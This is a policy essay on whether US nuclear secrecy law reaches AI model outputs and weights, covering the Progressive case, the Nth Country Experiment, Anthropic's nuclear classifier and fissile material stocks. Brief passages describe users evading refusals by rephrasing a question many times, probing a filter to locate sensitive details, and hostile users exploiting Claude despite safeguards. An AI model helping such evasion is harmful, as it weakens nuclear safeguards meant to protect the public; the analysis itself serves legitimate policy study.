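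In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on open shelves in the Los Alamos library for several years, and several newspaper and magazine articles had touched on the same ideas. Warren refused in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* opinion (1979). He ruled that the government's mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He considered the press articles too speculative to match Morland's detailed account.

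The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had investigated the subject independently. Quist recounts that the government dropped its case after essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

### What the case settled

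Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. That precedent is weak, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and this one was preliminary. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without deciding whether Warren was right (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

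Another judge could still find Warren's reasoning persuasive. He held that the Act applied to a magazine and its private authors, that "communicates" includes publishing, and that the relevant sections were not too vague or broad as applied to this article. His opinions also support the view that a skilled combination of public facts can be secret.

But because Warren found that the article would cause serious and immediate damage, he never had to decide whether information can be secret from birth when its release would do no harm. He added that this damage would have justified the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. No appeals court has ruled on the doctrine in this case or a similar one, and no jury has had to decide what a private author had "reason to believe".

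### John Aristotle Phillips's student paper

Phillips wrote his Princeton bomb design under the physicist Freeman Dyson. There is little evidence that the government formally classified the design, though it is often cited as an example of the doctrine, including in the Princeton CITP post. Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data includes *The Progressive*, several companies and an earlier magazine article, but not Phillips.

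His absence from that list does not settle the question, because officials in 1976 did not have to put such a decision in writing or publish a notice. The rules requiring both came more than twenty years later. If the paper did contain Restricted Data, it would have been secret from the moment Phillips wrote it, without any order for a historian to find. Saying the government "classified" it might therefore mean that officials made a formal decision, or only that an official thought the paper should not circulate.

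The paper is better evidence of what a student could assemble from public sources than of what the law does about it. It is limited evidence even of the former, because nobody built the device, and a weapons scientist who knew whether it would work could not have said so publicly. The government's Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young physicists tried to design a bomb without secret information, tested the same idea more carefully.

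### Is the doctrine constitutional and workable?

The best argument for controlling compilations is that public writing on nuclear weapons mixes true claims with false ones. Someone who selects the true ones and puts them in order adds something valuable, even if every sentence was already in a library. Under the department's rules, several unclassified facts can form a classified statement when combined in a particular way, and a large collection can be classified for its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". Supporters can also cite the German graphite mistake, where one missing result may have held back a whole programme.

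The free-speech objection is that this gives the government control over ideas that citizens work out for themselves. Ordinary secrecy rules mainly bind people who agreed to keep the government's secrets, and Morland had not agreed to this. Knoll argued that the country's security depended on open and informed debate rather than on an ineffective system of secrecy. Warren answered that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details of a hydrogen bomb. This is probably true of most policy questions, but less so of Morland's, because he wanted to show how little the secrecy protected. Readers could hardly judge that claim without seeing what an outsider could find.

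The vagueness objection seems stronger. The Act's phrase "all data concerning" atomic weapons would cover a history book if officials had not declassified most of what it contains. Authors can't consult the classification guides to learn which facts are still secret, because the department limits the guides to people who need them for their work. *The Progressive*'s editors had less reason to complain of vagueness, since the department told them that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help remove it, but only because they had sent in a draft. An author who asks the department for advice may get a warning, which makes it harder to deny having had "reason to believe" that publication would do harm.

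Read literally, the rules require any private author who produces material that potentially contains Restricted Data, and intends to publish it, to have the department review it first. The department could not review every novel, blog post and physics thesis that might qualify, and most of their authors have probably never heard of the requirement. This problem would be much greater for text from AI models.

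In practice the system has depended on cooperation. In 1950 *Scientific American* removed several sentences from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. Bethe supported the government's side in court 29 years later. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges when the Commission asked them to. Such requests can work when only a few people have the information and all are willing to keep quiet. They are much less effective when the information comes from public sources, because a stranger can piece it together independently, as Hansen did while the injunction against *The Progressive* was still in force.

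## Does Restricted Data law reach what an AI model says?

Morland and his editors knew what was in his article before they tried to publish it. A language model writes a new answer for each user, and nobody at the company reads most of them. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue in their CITP post that the Atomic Energy Act could still apply. They think there is "a high chance" of liability if a model communicates Restricted Data, even if it only combined public sources.

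The post's argument is strong on whether a model's answer can be secret, but much weaker on what the developer must have known. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI model, and the post seems to have drawn no detailed legal reply. It is unclear whether the Energy Department has given developers any guidance on model outputs. Lawyers therefore have to reason from the Act itself, which dates from 1954, the department's rules, and Judge Warren's preliminary ruling in the *Progressive* case.

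### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The legal definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information, not on who produced it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained", so a secret fact has the same status in a chat window as in a laboratory report. If a model states a fact that the department already treats as Restricted Data, the answer contains Restricted Data, whether the model learned the fact from a leaked document or derived it from physics.

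An AI model's answer is harder to classify if it contains new information. The Department of Energy's rules don't make clear whether privately generated information is classified before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs an order. Neither official could review millions of chats.

Zhang and Henderson are most interested in answers that combine public facts. Under the rules, a secret combination of a few specific facts is an "association", which a trained reviewer can classify using the department's guides. A large, sensitive collection of facts is a "compilation", and if no guide covers it, only the department's Director of Classification can decide that it is Restricted Data. A chatbot's long synthesis of public sources looks more like a compilation, so whether it is secret may depend more on an official's judgement than the phrase "born secret" suggests.

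Models also make mistakes, and the phrase "all data concerning" weapon design does not exclude false data. But the rules allow officials to classify new information only if they could reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk. A design that would not work probably does not meet that standard, though the developer usually can't tell whether a design would work.

### Who communicates it?

The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to "whoever" has access to or control over the data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to someone else. The department's rules define a "person" to include companies, universities and foreign governments, but not software, so a prosecutor would need to charge a human or an organisation.

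The developer is the obvious candidate, since it controls the model and delivers the answers. Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs. But a developer could reply that, unlike a magazine deciding what to print, it never chose or saw the answer. If a user got the answer by rephrasing a refused question fifty times, the user arguably did more to produce it than anyone at the company.

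Receiving the answer is a crime only if the user intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If a chatbot gives Restricted Data to a curious student, and its developer had no idea it could, perhaps nobody has committed an offence. The student could commit one later by posting the answer online with reason to believe this would do harm.

AI companies that sell to the government may also be liable under Section 2277 of the U.S. Code, the insiders' offence that applies even without a reason to expect harm. It covers government contractors and their employees, and its text is not limited to data they learned from the government. But the contractor must have communicated the data "knowingly", which would be hard to prove for an automated answer.

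### What must the developer have had reason to believe?

For anyone who does not intend harm, the main offence requires "reason to believe" that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to assume this requirement was met once he found that Morland's article could do serious damage. They think a court could reason the same way about a developer whose model revealed a dangerous combination of concepts.

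The comparison is weak for a criminal case. Warren was ruling on a request for an injunction, but a prosecutor would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt. Warren was also considering a specific article, and the department had already told the editors that it contained Restricted Data. A developer may know only that the model might give some user a dangerous answer.

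An injunction against releasing a model seems more plausible. If NNSA testers found that an unreleased model could produce Restricted Data, the department could tell the developer and ask it to delay the release. A developer that insisted on releasing the model would be in roughly the same position as *The Progressive*.

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that developers' own warnings could count against them. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had warned a year earlier that frontier models "might pose real risks" in the cyber and CBRN domains within two or three years, and that these risks were now substantially closer. A prosecutor could use this to show that the company foresaw the danger. But the warning covered several kinds of risk, identified no dangerous nuclear output, and used "might" where the statute uses "will". If courts treated such warnings as admissions, company lawyers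 would have good reason to stop them, and the public would learn less about the risks.

Private knowledge would be stronger evidence. If the NNSA had told a developer that its model gave a dangerous answer, the developer would find it hard to claim ignorance. Even a classifier's flag might matter, since it marks a particular conversation as possible weapons work. If the company let the conversation continue, a prosecutor could argue that the flag gave the company reason to believe the next answer would be misused. A company that monitors its users could then be at greater legal risk than one that doesn't. The government seems unlikely to prosecute a company for using a safeguard that the NNSA helped to build, but the statute does not rule it out. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for the main offences.

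The developer could also raise a free-speech defence. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution protects a language model's output. It has allowed some limits on speech for national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for example, it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. A court might well protect a reactor textbook more than working bomb instructions, whether a person or a model wrote them.

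### Are the weights themselves secret?

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only certain outputs would be secret. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open model's weights, the model itself might be "born secret" from the moment training encoded the information in it, though they add that this might apply only to the weights responsible.

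Identifying those weights would be difficult, because they may also help the model answer ordinary physics questions. A capable model might also work out an answer it never memorised. A physics textbook isn't Restricted Data just because a good student could use it to design a weapon, and a developer could argue the same about a model that reasons from basic science.

The rules also don't clearly distinguish between open and closed models. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. An output filter would not obviously make a set of weights unclassified, just as locking a secret document in a filing cabinet does not make it unclassified. If weights can be classified matter, a company with a closed model might be storing Restricted Data on commercial servers where employees without clearances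 work on it.

The distinction makes more sense if it is about communication. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone whatever they contain, and can't take it back. If it keeps the weights private, it may still communicate a particular answer, but it has not communicated the weights to the public. Zhang and Henderson think the Act may already prevent developers from releasing some capable open models, because safeguards added after training are "fairly porous".

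Open developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) describes how researchers from Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this by filtering the training data. Their models resisted later attempts to add the knowledge back. The study concerned biological threats, though, and Restricted Data can be harder to filter because a combination of public facts may be secret, and the developer doesn't know which combinations are.

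### Could the Act block state AI laws?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden part of it, because Congress may have reserved the subject of nuclear secrets entirely for the federal government. Under a doctrine called field pre-emption, states can't regulate such a subject, even if their rules don't conflict with federal ones.

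This seems right for a state law that tried to define nuclear secrets or decide who may receive them, but less convincing for one that makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety. The Act also gives the federal government no special control over information about biological or chemical weapons. A state rule requiring developers to publish a general safety plan would probably survive too, though a state might not be able to demand the results of nuclear tests.

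Congress could settle the question by writing a pre-emption rule for AI. Congressional Republicans tried to add one to the annual defence bill in November 2025, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI expected that courts might need years to work out which “generally applicable” state laws an exception to such a rule would protect.

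### How engineers can filter for a line they can't see

A company cannot make its classifier follow the Restricted Data boundary exactly, because it is not allowed to read the department's classification guides. The NNSA's indicator list is a less sensitive substitute.

Neither partner has said publicly which legal regime covers the list. Gault's article describes it as "controlled but not classified", which could mean several things. It could be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a category that the Atomic Energy Act created for some sensitive information that is not secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, this category includes only government information about atomic energy defence programmes that meets several further tests. An NNSA list might qualify, or it might instead be Controlled Unclassified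 Information, a broader label that agencies across the government use.

The answer could affect whether other companies can get the list. If the list is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, the department's rules limit who may have access to it, set minimum standards for its physical protection and provide for penalties. Anthropic could then explain its general method to the Frontier Model Forum but might not be free to share the list.

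If a classifier followed the boundary of secret information exactly and visibly blocked each secret answer, a patient user could vary a question until the block disappeared and so learn which detail was sensitive. A broader list used as a substitute reveals less, as does a classifier that flags conversations without telling the user.

### One student, three conversations

Suppose a student taking a reactor engineering course asks a chatbot about the fuel, cooling and behaviour of a civilian power reactor. The department's rules presume that this information is unclassified. They make an exception for uranium enrichment technology, so a follow-up question about enrichment could lead to Restricted Data even if it came from the course reading list. The classifier should let the whole conversation through unless something suggests an interest in weapons.

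The student then turns to the history of nuclear weapons. The rules presume that the date, location and approximate yield of an American nuclear test are public, but not the detailed design of even a retired weapon. A question about a Cold War warhead could therefore involve Restricted Data while giving the classifier little evidence of the student's intentions. Anthropic's classifier has wrongly flagged discussions of current events, and it could wrongly flag discussions of history too.

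In the third conversation, the student pastes in scattered public claims about weapons and asks the model to pick out the correct ones and combine them. Each claim may be lawful to read and repeat, but the model's answer might be Restricted Data. A filter that checks the whole conversation can detect that the student is trying to assemble something, which a filter that checks one message at a time could miss because each message may contain only harmless facts.

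Even then, the law and the classifier apply different tests. The classifier can flag a request before the model answers, and that flag would be correct even if the model refused or got everything wrong. Under the Act, the main questions are whether the answer contained Restricted Data and what the people responsible intended or had reason to believe. A filter that only flags conversations for later review also doesn't prevent the communication.

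The two boundaries differ in coverage as well:

| Subject of the conversation | Could the answer be Restricted Data? | Should a filter for weapons development flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Special features of naval reactors | Yes | Usually not |
| Where American warheads are deployed | Yes, or Formerly Restricted Data | Not for this purpose |
| A declassified report on weapon design | No, unless the answer adds something secret | Yes, if the user seems to be planning a weapon |
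| Secretly buying equipment for a weapons programme | Usually not | Yes |
| A dirty bomb made with a stolen hospital source | Generally not | Only if it also covers radiological devices |

The law is broader for military secrets that would be of little use in building a first bomb, but narrower for smuggling and procurement, where a weapons effort may need help that doesn't involve secret physics. The last row shows the clearest gap, because the definition does not mention radiological devices and the radioactive material in a typical hospital source is not "special nuclear material". A developer that tried only to avoid communicating Restricted Data could therefore leave out radiological attacks, which the National Academies consider the more likely kind.

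### Clear thresholds or downstream controls?

Zhang and Henderson suggest two responses. The first is for the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear secrecy problem and explain how developers should test for it. They want the tests to cover open-weight models and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with software tools. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers also need a clear way to get their models tested.

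A developer should be able to learn what the law requires before releasing a model, both out of fairness and because no one can recall published weights. But a precise threshold could itself reveal secret information. The NNSA could avoid this by running a confidential test and telling the developer only whether the model passed, though the developer would then have to trust a result it could not check.

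In July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill for a more formal testing programme, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. National laboratories would test the most advanced models and help to develop technical standards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

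The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data" (Deseret News, 2026), listed separately from helping someone unlawfully develop or acquire a weapon. The sponsors therefore seem to accept Zhang and Henderson's premise that a model can generate Restricted Data, and they treat this as a problem even when it gives nobody practical help. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

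The bill's thresholds determine which developers must take part, based on $2 billion of investment in AI over five years or on the computing power used in training. Zhang and Henderson want a different kind of threshold. Investment and computing power are easier to measure than nuclear knowledge, but they do not show when a model's answers become secret. A smaller company could also adapt a powerful open model without reaching either threshold.

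Zhang and Henderson's second response is to rely less on restricting information and more on "downstream interventions" later in a weapons effort, which could include guarding nuclear material and watching for suspicious purchases. Morland and Phillips put together sensitive ideas without a language model. If ordinary people can soon do the same with a chatbot, the government will have little chance of keeping those ideas secret. Downstream interventions would still work against someone using a foreign model, an unmonitored open model or a library. They also don't require anyone to decide when a combination of public facts becomes a secret.

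## The objection that a model without secrets has none to leak

A chatbot can communicate Restricted Data only if it can produce it. Heidy Khlaaf doubts that Claude can, as she said in Gault's October 2025 WIRED article. Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theater. On this view, the company is taking credit for withholding information that Claude never had.

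### Khlaaf's argument

Detailed weapon designs are secret, so they should be missing from Claude's training data. Khlaaf applies this reasoning to the NNSA's tests as well. If the agency's experts questioned Claude for a year and got little of value, Khlaaf would attribute this to the missing data, while Anthropic could take it as evidence that the experts had probed thoroughly and that the model was safe. Without the data, Claude could not have answered either good or bad questions usefully, so the tests would not show which questions are dangerous to put to a model that knows more. They would therefore be a weak basis for a classifier.

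Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue more broadly, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, that what the AI industry calls red teaming can't support a claim of safety. Safety engineers normally start from a specific use and an agreed limit on acceptable risk, then check whether the system stays within that limit. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against set requirements. AI red teamers instead probe a general-purpose model for harmful outputs and use what they find to update its safeguards, which other researchers have repeatedly broken. Anthropic does have a threshold for CBRN weapons, but it depends on whether a model could "significantly" help someone, which is hard to judge from a test result.

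Khlaaf also points to the numerical errors that language models make, a serious weakness in a field that depends on calculation. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Khlaaf co-wrote about companies that want AI to draft licensing documents for reactors, makes the fullest case about accuracy. It cites an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50% on factual questions with a single correct answer. In another study, small changes in wording cut models' accuracy on medical questions by up to 38%. Nuclear systems are expected to be 95% to 99% reliable. If a model is too unreliable to write a reactor's safety documents, it seems odd to fear that it could design a bomb.

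The comparison with a reactor operator is imperfect. An operator has to get everything right, because one missed fault can cause an accident, whereas someone using a chatbot for weapons work can discard bad answers if they can recognise a good one. Recognising a good answer takes expertise, though, so a model's errors are probably less of an obstacle to trained physicists than to novices.

The argument about the NNSA's tests also depends on a result that the public has never seen. If Claude's answers worried the testers, the explanation about missing data fails. Even if Claude gave only bad answers, the agency's experts could have written useful risk indicators. The indicators describe conversations rather than what Claude knows, and the experts know from their own work what a weapons programme needs to find out. Anthropic says that the red teaming "informed" the list, but not how much.

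The premise that the training data contains no secrets is also uncertain. Secrets sometimes get into public text. During the *Progressive* case, for example, two weapons reports containing secrets were found on the open shelves at Los Alamos. Companies may also obtain more sensitive data in future. Khlaaf's own AI Now Institute report allows for this, warning that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would carry some of it in its weights, where attackers might extract it.

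### Building the safeguard before the danger

Anthropic replies that safeguards should come before the dangerous ability. It similarly writes in its announcement that it needs to watch for dangerous technical knowledge "as AI models become more capable".

The NNSA first tested Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic announced the classifier 16 months later. A company that waited to start until its model had given a dangerous answer might go just as long without a specialised filter, while users kept asking questions.

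However, precaution alone would justify a classifier for nearly any harm that a better model might make possible, and companies can't build one with a government agency for each. Anthropic therefore needs some reason to expect that better models will have this particular ability. The reason doesn't have to be very strong, since a classifier that only flags conversations has little effect on users as long as false alarms are rare.

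In Gault's article, Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks a model might usefully combine information scattered across many scientific papers, but he wants companies to explain whose misuse their safeguards are meant to prevent and how they think it would happen. A company worried about an amateur looking for basic explanations needs a different safeguard from one worried about a state's engineers solving a narrow technical problem.

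Khlaaf similarly wants people who warn about AI in general to make testable claims. "Scientific claims require falsifiability," Khlaaf said in September 2026, in a remark about AI wiping out humanity that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. Anthropic's critics could test a stated risk model.

The most specific public account of combining scattered information is *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), which reports on two online meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts. The Frontier Model Forum funded the meetings. Participants generally thought the main risk was that a model could draw useful conclusions from more detailed public information than most people could work through alone. It might even "fill in" passages that officials had redacted.

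These meetings were about theft from nuclear facilities and sabotage rather than bomb design. Licensing files and environmental assessments describe real buildings, so a model that reads thousands of pages of them might well learn something about a particular site. It is less clear that physics papers contain comparable details about a weapon. Some participants also noted that software could sift large amounts of data long before the latest models, and remained unsure how much those models add.

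### The Nth Country Experiment

Khlaaf's objection would be much weaker if people could work out official secrets from public text. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested this in the 1960s, when American officials were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records of the experiment, most of them heavily redacted.

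Livermore gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that a country could build in small numbers. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapon was supposed to "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

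The physicists could read only open literature and had to avoid classified information. They could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. A committee supervised them but communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal how good an idea was.

Livermore expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. They thought their design was credible without a real test, but saw no way to make that claim about a hydrogen bomb.

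They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Dobson and his colleagues needed security clearances from the start because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data. Department of Energy reviewers have since withheld even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists consulted. So officials apparently think knowing which public sources to read is itself sensitive.

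This is strong evidence against the simplest form of Khlaaf's objection. Three people who had read only public material produced something that the government still keeps secret. John Aristotle Phillips's student paper also counts against the objection, but no weapons laboratory has published a verdict on it.

The experiment has several limits:

- The physicists were exceptional. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. All three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus emphasises that Livermore chose them for their ignorance, but they were ignorant of weapons, not of physics.
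- They worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report discusses "possible security leaks" that they noticed there and in the open literature. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how much these leaks helped.
- Nobody built the device. The experiment assumed that the country would have the factories and staff, and that producing plutonium would be its largest expense.

The experiment showed that public information was enough for very able physicists with three years to spend on it, but not whether a language model can make the same connections.

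The result is also a problem for Anthropic, because if a library was enough in 1967, the information was already available, and a chatbot can only speed up the work or help people who could not have managed alone. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought a terrorist group could possibly develop a nuclear weapon, but only if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Such a group would probably need a chatbot less than most groups would.

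### Knowledge that isn't written down

Frank doubted that a bomb's secrets could easily pass between countries on paper. In the briefings on the experiment, Frank recalled that people commonly believed after the Second World War that a few sheets of paper could give another country "the secret" of the atomic bomb. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect the understanding behind them to be much harder to transfer.

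The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi turned this idea into a detailed argument in a 1995 paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They contrast tacit knowledge, some of which may be impossible to put into words, with explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Alisa Carrigan used their definitions in *Learning to build the bomb* (Physics Today, 2007) to examine where new nuclear states find their workforce.

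MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the first bomb. As they recounted in The Independent, physicists on the Manhattan Project thought that producing the fissile material would be the hard part and that turning it into a weapon would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

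Applied to AI, this objection is stronger than Khlaaf's. It would apply even to a model that had read every classified document, because the missing skill was never written down. It also suggests that a good written answer may be less useful to its reader than it appears. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, gives an incomplete list of what a would-be nuclear state needs, including chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A chatbot could replace only some of these.

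The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against part of the argument. Its participants designed a weapon without learning from experienced designers, and their report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But no machine shop tried, and trying might have exposed the problems that surprised Los Alamos.

*Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008), a reply to Carrigan, argues that there is no permanent sharp line between tacit and explicit knowledge. Something that only an experienced technician knows may later be written in a manual. Chatbots might blur the line further. A user can describe what went wrong with equipment and ask for the likely cause, which is more like asking an experienced colleague than reading a manual. The advice is still limited by the quality of the description, and the user still has to carry it out by hand.

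In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) go further. They think models trained on scientific papers, technical manuals and simulation data may be able to guide less experienced people through weaponization. In their worst case, the most advanced systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

Allison and Herzog also discuss a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier programmes, and buying advanced equipment did not remove those problems. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most countries will already have people who are good at using it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core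 of the military's drone operations.

The analogy shows how quickly people can adapt a skill they already have. It is less informative about weapons manufacturing, because flying a racing drone is close to flying a military one, while using a chatbot well is much further from making a nuclear weapon.

Allison and Herzog's mathematical model can't settle this either. They define a "Relative Advantage Index" as P(t) − D(t), where P is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme at time t and D is the world's ability to detect one. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detectors ahead. P then rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves, while D rises in occasional steps, usually after a crisis. If the index becomes positive, a secret programme is more likely to succeed than to be caught. They chose the numbers to explore possible futures, not to make predictions.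 Because they assume how much AI helps a proliferator, the results can't be evidence for it. They also acknowledge that there is little systematic research on whether language models could help nuclear weapons spread.

### OpenAI's test of o1

OpenAI published one of the few open tests of this kind in December 2024, in the system card for its o1 model. The work involved nine experts and 87 questions that required expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. The company said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data.

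The conclusion is limited because testers who work only from public information can't check whether a model gets the secret steps right. Outsiders therefore have to choose between a test they can examine and one, like the NNSA's, that covers the most sensitive knowledge.

The result is also two years old. It covers one early reasoning model, which much more capable models have since replaced.

### What better models change

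In 2023, language models matched undergraduates on some standardised tests. By 2025, according to Allison and Herzog, they showed competence in specialised scientific and engineering work, though often within a narrow area and less reliably than a human researcher. By late 2026, the strongest models were solving open problems in mathematics. Old examples of chatbots failing at basic arithmetic are therefore poor evidence of what a current model can do.

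Skill at arithmetic is not a very good test of how dangerous a model is, because a model doesn't need to do a long calculation if it can write and run a program that does it. The Nth Country physicists likewise relied on Livermore's computers for their calculations. Allison and Herzog point out that much of the software for advanced physical modelling is now open source or commercially available.

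Khlaaf still considers accuracy a fundamental problem, and said in a 2026 statement about military uses of AI that generative models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". Figures like that can be right for a hard test of factual recall, but accuracy varies greatly with the task and with whether the model can look things up or check its work. Models do still make things up, which is a good reason not to let one choose military targets, but someone can get useful help from a source that is often wrong.

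Greater general ability does not necessarily bring uplift. Allison and Herzog expect it to, because companies train models to be good at mathematics, programming and science for commercial reasons, and those skills carry over to weapons work. This is a plausible inference, not a measurement. A model could be excellent at physics and still add little to a weapons effort held up by a shortage of material or skilled machinists, or it might refuse to help.

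Evidence from real misuse is more relevant. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, September 2026) covered an Anthropic report on hostile users who had used Claude for military purposes despite its safeguards. People doing weapons work evidently find a commercial chatbot worth using. But missile engineering is different from nuclear weapon design, and the fact that people used Claude does not show how much it helped them.

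Measuring that would take a controlled trial like the one Anthropic ran for biological weapons in 2025. No comparable nuclear trial appears to be public. Weapons scientists with security clearances would have to grade the participants' plans, and the grades might themselves be Restricted Data because they would show which plans were correct.

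## The argument that fissile material, not knowledge, is the barrier

No nuclear weapon design works without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. On this view, would-be bomb makers fail mainly because they can't get either material. Even if a trial showed that a chatbot could take a group of amateurs all the way to a sound design, they would still need the material to build a bomb.

Case Lackner and Kara argue that a modern weapon is probably beyond a terrorist group, but that a crude device might be possible with information that is already public. If such a group still has no bomb, something other than missing information must be stopping it, and specialists generally think the obstacle is lack of access to nuclear material.

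### Why the material is hard to make

Even hydrogen bombs need fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in a usable form. To obtain them, a state can mine, process and enrich uranium, or irradiate uranium in a reactor and reprocess the spent fuel to extract plutonium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

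Both routes require industrial plants, which Allison and Herzog note either give off detectable emissions or are large enough to observe, but the final work on a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on material production, the step that both limits a weapons programme and reveals it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the uranium further.

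*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency uses these figures to plan its inspections, and that they are not, as people often think, the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

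The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn stolen or diverted material into finished metal parts. The estimate is 7 to 10 days if the material is already metal, and 3 to 12 months if it is uranium enriched to less than 20%. These estimates assume that the state has built and tested everything else in advance, so they are much too short for a terrorist group. Inspectors treat missing material as an emergency because a prepared state could use it so quickly.

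### How much there is and who guards it

The material is hard to get, but it isn't scarce. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates world stocks each year. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives these figures for the start of 2025:

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | About 1,240 tonnes | About 570 tonnes |
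| In weapons or available for them | About 1,100 tonnes | About 140 tonnes |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | About 8 tonnes | About 165 tonnes |

The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities, so the argument depends on how well owners guard this material. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which operators put several independent layers of physical and computer security around each target so that no single failure lets a thief in. They protect the most sensitive material most strictly. The strictest category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, both well below a significant quantity.

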